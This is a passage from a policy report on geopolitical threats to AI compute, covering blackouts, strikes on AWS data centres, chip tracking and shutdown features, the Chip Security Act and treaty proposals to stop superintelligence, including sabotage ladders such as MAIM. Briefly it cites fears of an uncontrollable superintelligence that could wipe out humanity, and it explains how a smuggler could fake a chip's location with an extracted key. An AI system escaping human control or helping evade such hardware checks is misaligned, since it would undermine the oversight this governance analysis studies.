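| Start of collapse | Area without power | Fall in traffic | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Western half, including Havana | Nearly half | About 17 hours |
| 16 March | Whole island | About 65 per cent | Over 30 hours |
| 21 March | Whole island | Up to 77 per cent | About 27 hours |

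These figures cover all internet use, and nobody has published separate ones for AI. But Cubans' access to online models probably fell by a similar amount.

The oil cut-off is only one cause of the blackouts. Before it began, Cloudflare recorded power failures that disrupted Cuba's internet in October 2024 and in March and September 2025. William LeoGrande, an American University professor who studies Cuba, told KIOS that the grid's equipment is "way past its normal useful life". Still, three collapses in one month far exceed the earlier rate, and a fuel shortage leaves a weak grid with little in reserve. The Straits Times' *‘Agony’ in Cuba amid third nationwide blackout in six months* (2026) reports that the whole island lost power again on 6 July.

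KIOS reports that the United States wanted Cuba to release political prisoners and liberalise its politics and economy in return for lifting sanctions. These demands had nothing to do with AI. The Indian Express' *Cuba hit with nationwide blackout as US pressure continues* (2026) reports that Díaz-Canel accused the United States of blocking fuel to provoke unrest.

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Iran mined the Strait of Hormuz and required ships to get its permission to pass. The United States imposed a naval blockade on Iran in April. A truce and a memorandum in June gave way to renewed strikes and a renewed blockade in July, according to the Russian magazine Profil's *Американские военные заверяют в полной открытости Ормузского пролива для судоходства* (2026). By late November CENTCOM claimed to have turned back nearly 150 ships since July and to have kept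 Iran from exporting at least $30 billion of crude oil. The United States wanted Iran to end uranium enrichment and stop supporting armed groups in the region, according to Hindustan Times' *How US Navy is enforcing Strait of Hormuz blockade*. Iran calls the blockade an act of aggression and says it will break it.

The blockade's effect on connectivity is hard to detect because Iran's government had already shut down the internet on 28 February, cutting traffic to well under one per cent of its previous level. During the shutdown, the government was a greater obstacle to Iranians' use of foreign AI models than the blockade was. Ohlsen reports that access began to return on 26 May, after 88 days, and that traffic later settled at about 59 per cent of its level before the shutdown. American warships were still enforcing the blockade in late May, so it did not stop Iranians from getting back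 online.

Countries outside the war felt the disruption in Hormuz mainly through fuel prices. The Maritime Executive's *Trump Announces U.S. Blockade of the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) forecast that the blockade would take another one to two million barrels a day off the world market and hasten fuel rationing. Higher fuel prices would raise costs for data centres that often run on diesel, though nobody appears to have measured the effect on computing.

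### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

Early on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone came down near a third AWS site, in Bahrain. In Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026), the company reported structural damage and power loss, and firefighting caused water damage.

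AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are separate clusters of data centres, so that services can keep running if one zone fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once. Banking, payment, ride-hailing and food delivery services failed. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

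Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure. AI may have been part of the reason. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude. The military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its systems. Even if they did, Iran would have been targeting American forces, not the banks and delivery companies that lost service.

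Further drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region on 23 March, and the whole region went offline in April after losing a second zone. In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Customers had already lost the region by then, so such a strike would have changed little for them.

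Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that on 15 September AWS gave up on recovering anything stored only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere, as AWS had advised after the first strikes. Those who had neither moved nor kept a backup outside the affected sites lost their data permanently. A company that rents computing power can protect its data fairly cheaply by keeping a copy in another country, although some governments forbid this for sensitive data.

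The threat of another strike gives an attacker more bargaining power than a completed one, because the attacker cannot offer to restore a destroyed data centre in return for concessions. AWS was still replacing equipment in the UAE more than six months after the strikes. Around the start of December, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, named data centres that American companies are building in the region as possible targets, according to Head Topics' *U.S. and Iran Tensions Surge as Strait of Hormuz Fighting Intensifies* (2026). He predicted a collapse of the American capital market, which suggests he wanted to frighten American investors rather than the companies' Gulf customers.

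Host countries still have to plan for such attacks. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that the UAE is considering dispersing a major AI data centre project over several sites and building parts of it underground. Poorer countries hoping to host foreign data centres would find such protection harder to afford.

### Submarine cables

When someone in Brazzaville asks an American model a question, the request usually leaves Africa through a submarine cable, and the answer comes back the same way. If the cable breaks, internet providers switch to other cables, land links through neighbouring countries or satellites. A break may have little effect in a country with many such links, but it can remove most of the capacity at once in a country with few.

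An incident on the West Africa Cable System, which runs along Africa's Atlantic coast, disrupted internet service in the Republic of Congo around midnight at the start of 2 January 2026. Cloudflare saw the country's traffic fall to 82 per cent below its expected level. Traffic returned to normal about 63 hours later, on the afternoon of 4 January. The operator Congo Telecom had activated backup links but warned of slow connections at busy times.

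Some AI use would continue during an outage like this. A written question and its answer use very little data, so a chatbot may still work over a crowded backup link. Video and voice services would suffer more, and a company could not realistically upload a large dataset to train a model abroad. Anyone who could reach a server in Brazzaville over the local network could still use an open-weight model running on it.

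Small islands are similarly exposed. On 21 June a fibre cut near Saint Lucia reduced traffic from Karib Cable, one of the country's largest providers, to almost nothing for about 20 hours, and national traffic fell by about 60 per cent. Cloudflare does not attribute either outage to sabotage. Fishing gear and ships' anchors cause most of the world's 150 to 200 cable faults a year, so it is difficult to prove that a particular break was deliberate.

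Governments can also cut internet connections without damaging cables. In March, during a presidential election, internet traffic in the Republic of Congo fell to near zero for about 60 hours. Cloudflare calls this a shutdown, although the authorities never explained it. It lasted almost as long as the cable outage and stopped a larger share of traffic.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of states sabotaging another state's technology programme with software. It damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. David Sanger of the *New York Times* and other journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it.

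The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that follows Iran's nuclear programme, estimated in December 2010 that the Stuxnet worm might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them within months. The worm also spread to tens of thousands of computers unrelated to the plant. This led to its discovery, after which Iran could defend against it.

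Experts still disagree about how much time Iran lost. Sanger reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, but that other experts were sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), examined international inspectors' data and found that Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the attacks. She argued that Stuxnet may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that it then fixed. The dispute depends on how fast Iran would have expanded without the worm, which is hard to know because its centrifuges often broke down anyway. Predicting how long sabotage would delay a rival's AI project is similarly difficult.

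A developing country might take longer to recover from an attack on its AI chips than Iran took to recover from Stuxnet. Iran built its own centrifuges, so it could replace the broken ones without anyone's permission. A country that imports its chips would have to buy replacements abroad. If the supplier state required a licence for the sale, the country might have to request one from the government it suspected of the attack.

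## Location checks and remote switches in chips

Stuxnet's builders had to get their code into a guarded plant, but a chip supplier could build a means of control into the hardware before selling it. This would matter a great deal to buyers, because delivered chips currently keep working even if the supplier state refuses further licences. A supplier that can locate a chip has far less power than one that can turn it off, though public debate often calls either feature a "kill switch".

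### Tracking, renewable licences and remote shutdown

| Feature | What the supplier can do | If the buyer disconnects the chip | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | Learn roughly where the chip is | Reports stop, but the chip keeps working | In products |
| Renewable licence | Stop the chip by withholding the next licence | The chip stops when its licence runs out | Designs for AI chips, no working prototype |
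| Remote shutdown | Stop the chip by sending a command | The command cannot arrive | No public evidence of it in AI chips |

Nvidia introduced its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. The customer installs a small program that sends data about each GPU to Nvidia's cloud service. Wccftech reports that the software's location feature shows which country a chip is operating in. Nvidia describes the program as read-only and has published its code. On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the GPU can also prove its identity by signing data with a built-in certificate. Fleet Intelligence does not offer this proof for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

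The software was optional at first, but in November 2026 Nvidia started requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to enrol if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all non-American "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date. The software covers just over 100,000 GPUs, about as many as in one frontier training cluster.

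A renewable licence would work more like a prepaid electricity meter. The chip would count down an allowance as it computed, then stop unless it received a new licence with a valid digital signature. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a design that spreads 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Ansari found no working prototypes of such meters and cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that widespread deployment would take another four years.

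Renewable licences already exist in software. Nvidia's vGPU program, which lets several virtual machines share a GPU, obtains temporary licences from a server and restricts performance if it cannot get one. This restriction applies to the program, not to the chip.

Remote shutdown exists elsewhere in the chip industry. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, could remotely disable its most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Data centre operators can also turn off their own servers remotely. Governments worry about shutdown commands that someone else sends and the operator cannot refuse.

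### Locating a chip by signal delay

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have spent at most half of that travelling in each direction, so the chip's greatest possible distance from the server is

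$$200 \times \frac{10}{2} = 1{,}000 \text{ km}$$

If the server is in Singapore, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds could be in Johor or Jakarta, but not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. A careful verifier would assume that signals travel 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum, because radio and satellite links are faster than fibre. That raises the maximum distance to 1,500 km, which still rules out mainland China.

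The check can confirm that a chip is near the server but cannot prove that it is far away, because indirect cable routes, busy routers and the chip's own processing also delay the reply. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the chip's possible distance in fibre. A chip that has never left Johor may therefore reply too slowly for the check to rule out Shenzhen.

This is why the servers need to be nearby. If the only trusted server were in Virginia and the answer took 150 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 15,000 km of it, or about 85 per cent of the Earth's surface. Several servers in different places can narrow the search to the area where their circles overlap. But the verifier must trust each server's position and clock, since a dishonest operator could report a false time.

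Location checks therefore put countries with few data centres and poor connections at a disadvantage. When the cable incident of January 2026 pushed the Republic of Congo onto backup links, any check that had to take a longer route would have become less precise. A regulator that treated slow responses as suspicious would have penalised an honest operator in Brazzaville for a broken cable. If chips need a renewable licence to run, a long enough outage could stop them altogether.

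Location checks are imprecise even over a good connection. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That is too coarse to distinguish Brazzaville from Kinshasa, which lies just across the Congo River in the arms-embargoed Democratic Republic of Congo.

The location check also depends on the chip's private key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. A smuggler could put the key on an ordinary computer in Johor, which would answer the server promptly while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Without the key, that computer would have to forward each question to the chip in Shenzhen, and the delay would reveal that the chip was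 not in Johor.

A chip's location also does not show who is using it. A Chinese company renting GPUs in Johor would not change the result of any location check, so BIS would still need the customer screening in its November rule.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to catch chips that smugglers divert to China. The original version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. Exporters would also have had to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed users or been tampered with, according to US Congress records. An unofficial copy of the House bill on Congress.wiki shows that the department would also have had to look for other mechanisms that could serve "any national security or foreign policy objective". That wording was broad enough to cover using chips as leverage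 in unrelated disputes.

Later versions of the bill were milder. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved one by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version required neither location tracking nor remote shutdown. In June the bill's lead sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, proposed adding similar text to the annual defence bill.

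The June text, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI chips exported for data centres. The department could accept:

- periodic inspections at the buyer's site
- statements from a trusted company that it still controls the chips
- location checks by signal delay
- another method that reliably shows the chips have not gone to a forbidden destination

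The requirements could vary by region and by company, partly on foreign policy grounds, so Malaysian buyers might face stricter checks than German ones. The department could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user. None of this would apply to chips in the United States.

The text no longer contains the broad "foreign policy objective" wording for additional mechanisms. To address the criticism that the Act creates a switch, it also provides that nothing in it may be read as directing the department to require a kill switch, a feature that restricts where a chip works, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

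This passage is a good answer to the claim that the Act orders chipmakers to build a switch, but it offers less reassurance to foreign buyers because it does not prohibit one. It also preserves the department's other export control powers, so BIS could still try to make a shutdown feature a condition of a particular licence.

Opponents also doubt that the checks would be safe or reliable. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, an American policy group, compares them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in government access. A researcher found a major flaw in the chip in 1994, and hardly anyone adopted it. The comparison is more persuasive for a remote switch, which would be a valuable target for attackers, than for site inspections or a read-only program whose code anyone can examine.

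The American chip industry's main trade group called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says group member Nvidia told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not confirm this account. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, though nobody has shown publicly how well the software works against a determined smuggler.

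Some supporters of tighter controls think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, warns that periodic inspections may not be random, which would let a data centre move evidence before inspectors arrive. She adds that improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to put the Act in the final defence bill. Congress has yet to release and pass that bill. It has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act is likely to become law, though its final wording may differ from the June text.

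### China's complaint about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a Hopper chip for the Chinese market, to comply with American export limits. In mid-July 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it would allow sales to resume after a three-month halt. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip and submit supporting documents.

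The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no code, test results or circuit designs showing either feature in an H20. A proposal in Congress to add tracking was a reason to ask questions, but weak evidence that the chips already had it.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, repeated in a blog post that they contained no kill switches or spyware, and argued that such features would help hackers. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* also records the denial. Reber's argument gives Nvidia a plausible motive for leaving such features out, but the company did not provide an independent audit of the H20 with it.

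China also wanted its companies to buy more domestic chips, and Nvidia wanted to keep selling in China. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The devices were in the packaging and sometimes in the servers, not built into Nvidia's chips, so they did not contradict the company's denial, but they made it harder for foreign buyers to trust American assurances.

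### Why buyers cannot rule out a switch

A tester can prove that a chip has a remote switch by triggering it, but failing to trigger one is almost no evidence that the chip doesn't have one. If a shutdown command had to include a secret 128-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need roughly 10²² years to try all of the about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities.

Examining the hardware is also difficult. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so one of the 40,000-transistor security blocks that Ansari describes would account for one two-millionth of them. A laboratory could take a chip apart and photograph its layers, but this would destroy the chip and would not show for certain what the next one in the shipment contains. The supplier could also change the chip's behavior later by updating its firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware.

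Suspicion can therefore affect a government's behaviour even if no switch exists. A country that runs its tax system or hospitals on American chips may avoid a quarrel with Washington because it cannot be sure the chips would keep working. The United States would gain this influence without building a switch or making a threat.

However, buyers' suspicion of chips is a poor way for a supplier to win a particular concession. The buyer has received no demand, so it does not know what would satisfy the supplier, and the supplier cannot prove that complying would make the chips safe. Suspicion can also drive customers away. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) advises middle powers to be careful about entrusting their security to AI systems they do not control.

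### What honest buyers could gain

Location checks could also make chips easier to buy. The worry behind the five-country licence is that chips will be diverted. If a Brazilian company could prove its chips were still in Ceará, that would address the worry, and BIS would have less reason to make the company wait.

Three American companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, made this case in a letter to congressional leaders, saying that better verification would speed up export approvals and open new markets. The companies acknowledged in the letter that they develop tracking technology and would benefit, according to an NBC report relayed by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Along the same lines, the June text of the Act directs the Commerce Department to recommend any ways of relaxing export rules for countries whose chips have security mechanisms.

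But the department would not have to relax any restrictions. The five-country licence has no exemption for buyers who use Fleet Intelligence, so for now these buyers would accept tracking without a guaranteed benefit. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. A fairer bargain would set the benefit in advance, for example by automatically approving orders below a certain size if the buyer's existing chips passed their checks.

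Buyers would also want protection against location tracking being turned into remote control of their chips. Open designs are one safeguard. Ansari notes a recommendation to build the security processor from published designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which outsiders can check for hidden functions. Publishing the designs makes it harder to hide a backdoor in them, but the buyer still has to verify that the factory followed them.

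Sharing control of a renewable licence could limit what the supplier does with it. Suppose the supplier state, the buyer's government and a neutral body each held a key, and the chip accepted a new licence signed with any two. The supplier could not stop the chip on its own, because the other two could renew the licence, and the buyer could not keep a smuggled chip running on its own. If renewal needed all three signatures, any party could shut the chip down by refusing to sign, so the buyer would be worse off than with today's chips.

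The buyer would still have to trust that the chip followed the two-key rule. Inspections avoid that problem because they need no new feature in the chip. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them into data centres. A government that feared a hidden switch more than foreign inspectors might prefer inspections, but under the June text the US Commerce Department would choose the method.

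## Proposals to enforce AI limits on states that do not join

Supplier states have so far restricted AI access for their own security, commercial and diplomatic reasons. Some AI safety researchers want governments to use the same means, including sabotage, to stop any country from building dangerously advanced AI. No government has adopted their proposals, but several are detailed enough to show what would happen to a developing country that refused to join.

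### Why a single state could matter

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose postponing, possibly for decades, artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think nobody knows how to control such a system and that it could wipe out humanity. Experts disagree about how likely this is. If the danger is real, one state outside an agreement could defeat its purpose by building a system that threatens everyone.

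Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Few developing countries could afford a frontier cluster today. The proposal covers them anyway, partly because training keeps getting more efficient. By one estimate that the MIRI researchers cite, the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take

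$$\frac{10^{24}}{3^5} \approx 4 \times 10^{21}$$

Sixteen Nvidia H100s could do that in about three days. The trend may not last, but it explains why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as chips. It also means the case for policing small countries depends mostly on what they might do later.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its Executive Council, which could admit other members. A technical body would run inspections and propose changes to the rules, and either council member could veto its decisions. The main limits apply to the number of operations in a training run:

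| Operations in one training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Up to 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | Over 2 years |
| Above 10²³, when retraining a model older than the agreement | Prohibited | Over 73 days |

The ban applies to training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. A run at the limit would cost about $700,000, assuming a rental price of $2.50 an hour for an H100, so the ban covers work that almost any government could pay for. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody can predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

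Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The American data-centre control of November 2026 starts at 758 H100s.

If the University of Cape Town spent its whole $4.2 million infrastructure grant on H100s at that price, it could buy about 130. The university would have to declare them, and a training run that used them all for more than about 22 hours would need written approval from two inspectors at the site, one American and one Chinese, either of whom could refuse. The run would reach the absolute limit after about three months.

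Inspectors would also use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to check what the chips were doing. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The draft also allows for chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely, which would give the United States and China joint control over them. Foreign buyers of American chips already fear this kind of remote shutdown.

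The research rules would stop a Brazilian company from designing a more efficient AI chip if the technical body classed the work as banned. Parties could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would still be allowed unless it advanced general AI abilities.

States that stayed out would face a presumption of denial for AI chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would also have to authorise and track the sale of any other chip to those states if it was made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology. That would include processors for ordinary phones and laptops, which current American AI chip controls do not cover.

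People in countries that do not join could still rent monitored chips abroad, but Scher and colleagues note that the coalition could later ban them from renting chips or using AI models online. MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access has enough power over countries outside it.

### Protective Actions

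MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a related draft alongside their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its *Article XII* sets out what parties may do to a state, inside or outside the treaty, that appears to be trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, they should first try measures such as:

1. trade restrictions or economic sanctions
2. restrictions on assets
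3. visa bans
4. an appeal to the UN Security Council

If these failed, parties could turn to what the draft calls Protective Actions:

1. cyber operations to sabotage AI development
2. interception or seizure of chip clusters
3. military action to disable or destroy AI hardware and the facilities that support it

The lists run roughly from mild to severe, but the draft does not require a state to try every measure in order. A Protective Action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The attacking state must publish its reasons, targets and conditions for stopping. It may not use the action to change a government, take territory or extract resources, and it must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

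These conditions give the target more assurance than BIS offers countries that "tolerate evasion" of its chip rule, because a government that surrendered its chips under verification would know that the attack was supposed to end. Scher and colleagues, whose agreement contains almost the same article, argue that open threats deter better than vague ones and that written limits make abuse harder.

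But a single party may act on "credible evidence" without asking the other members first. Both drafts also presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A government outside the agreement that spent $1 million training a language model for its schools could therefore fall under Article XII, whatever it intended.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that governments would want to join a ban once they understood that superintelligence would kill them too. It says clear warnings from the major powers should deter the rest, though force "may be required". It cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a sign that such enforcement has worked before. That example looks weaker since the war of 2026, in which the United States was still demanding that Iran end enrichment.

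### Pressure through trade and chip access

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, posted on the web forum LessWrong, proposes a coalition that would start without the superpowers. It argues that countries too weak to win the AI race must otherwise back one superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty after it wins. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the coalition and limit imports of AI services from them. Penalties for dangerous development would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and full economic isolation.

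Unlike MIRI's agreement, this would let a country such as Brazil help write the rules from the start. But while the United States and China remained outside, restrictions on imported AI services would affect most of the leading models that members use. The export controls would also need the participation of countries with important parts of the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, because Brazil and Malaysia could not stop Nvidia from exporting chips by themselves.

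In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that the US government would never let other countries dictate its AI policy. He says that a middle-power plan from the organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, apparently the same one, relies on threats to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. If he is right, trade penalties would be only the first stage, and a developing country that joined could end up in a confrontation with its main supplier.

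*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, published online July 2025) proposes a non-proliferation regime that relies on chip access instead of force. The countries that supply advanced chips would form a Secure Chips Agreement, and an international AI agency would certify how each buyer country regulates frontier AI. Countries without certification could not import large quantities of the newest chips until they complied.

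Chip access would thus serve as both reward and penalty. Belfield thinks this would work because chips become obsolete so quickly that nobody can stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. He wants to prevent "compute havens", countries that attract AI companies with lax rules, just as tax havens attract money.

The plan is much narrower than MIRI's. Belfield estimates, from earlier work with colleagues, that the chips it covers make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips. He focuses on training runs of around 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times MIRI's limit. A university with a few servers would probably be unaffected. The agency would also have a duty to promote research and share the benefits of AI.

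Belfield acknowledges that critics could call the regime an unfair divide between those allowed a dangerous capability and those denied it. He replies that American chip controls already affect the whole world and that his plan at least gives excluded countries a way back in. This is a good answer for Malaysia or Brazil, if certification replaced their American licence requirement. It is less persuasive for India and Kenya, which need no such licence, because certification would add a new condition to purchases they can already make.

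### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Unlike the proposals above, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does not need a group of states to agree on common rules. It is described in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to dominating others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its AI project, much as nuclear powers expect retaliation for a nuclear attack.

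The threatened measures escalate as follows:

1. Spies find out how far the rival's project has advanced.
2. Insiders or hackers covertly spoil training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or their power supplies.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centres.
5. Threats extend to targets unrelated to AI.

The hope is that no state will go far down this list, because each side will either give up its bid for dominance or let others inspect its work. Hendrycks's summary for LessWrong, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, rejects voluntary industry pauses as an alternative because they would not remove governments' desire for military advantage.

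Critics doubt that rivals would detect a dangerous AI project in time. Satellites can find a huge data centre, but they cannot show whether it is serving customers or training a dangerous model, and they cannot detect a better algorithm. The forecaster Peter Wildeford argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states might also be too slow to react or unable to delay a project for long. The dispute over how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme supports his doubt about delay.

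The threshold for an attack is also unclear. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about AI systems that rapidly improve their own successors. AI already helps with programming and research, so rivals could disagree about when ordinary progress had become a bid for dominance. Under MAIM, a government would have to strike first based on an estimate of a rival's progress, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see.

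A strike on a data centre could start a war, especially if the data centre belonged to a nuclear power. Fear of attack may also make projects harder to monitor, because governments might disperse or bury their data centres, as the United Arab Emirates is considering.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja responded in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that intelligence agencies can learn a lot by spying on AI companies, and that deterrence has worked before despite unclear thresholds. Both points are plausible for the United States and China, which have the spies and weapons to threaten each other credibly.

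Under MAIM, a small state would be exposed to sabotage without being able to deter it. Kenya, for example, could lose a data centre but could not credibly threaten one in Virginia. It might benefit if fear restrained both superpowers, since neither could then dominate it through AI. But it would have no say in setting the limits, and hosting one side's servers could make it a target. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for keeping advanced chips away from hostile or reckless actors, and these chip controls are the main way the strategy would affect most developing countries.

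*Tom Davidson's Shortform* passes on an idea for giving weaker states some leverage. If the United States withdrew AI access from its allies, they could destroy American data centres, which would give Washington a reason to keep its promise of access. A country with American servers on its soil could do something similar by cutting off their power. But it would lose its AI service and its investors, and the United States could retaliate in many other ways. The threat might protect a large host with several suppliers, but a small host could probably use it only once.

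### Consent and the use of force

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The coalition's members could therefore agree not to sell chips to Kenya, subject to any trade agreements between them, but they could not oblige Kenya to observe the training limits.

Sabotage, seizure and military attack need a separate legal basis. The MIRI draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but a training run that might eventually lead to a dangerous system is much further from an attack than that. The parties would promise not to treat each other's Protective Actions as aggression, but that promise would not bind the country under attack.

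The UN Security Council could give the coalition a better legal basis. It can authorise force and impose obligations on all UN members, as it did in 2004 when it required every state to keep weapons of mass destruction out of terrorists' hands. The United States and China would need at least seven other votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. The drafts list an appeal to the Council among the steps to try first, but they do not require its approval for using force.

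Threatening a state with air strikes until it signed an AI agreement might also make the agreement void, because Article 52 of the Vienna Convention invalidates treaties obtained by threats of force that breach the UN Charter. When governments negotiated the convention in 1968 and 1969, a group of mostly developing countries wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure as well. Western governments resisted, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. A country that joined to escape a chip embargo would therefore probably be bound by its signature.

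### Who decides that a danger exists

Under MIRI's proposed agreement, the council can order an inspection or condemn a Protective Action only if both of its initial members agree. Washington could therefore block an inspection in Texas or a finding against an American strike, but South Africa would have no such veto. The council could also amend any part of the agreement without the other parties' consent.

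*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the full version of the book's treaty, is fairer to small states. Its 15-member council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected with attention to geography. Most decisions need a simple majority, and no member has a veto. All parties also meet in a conference, where each has one vote on overall policy. A single party could still attack first and face the council's review afterwards.

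Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council, saying it reflects who leads in AI and can act quickly. They expect most other countries to follow the United States and China, some of them reluctantly. MIRI's *The Coalition* argues that even these two rivals should work together against an AI that could destroy them both.

A small council may well be faster, but speed also makes mistakes more likely. Take invented figures in which one in 100 suspicious sites hides a dangerous project. Intelligence agencies correctly flag 90 per cent of the dangerous sites and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The chance that a flagged site is dangerous is then

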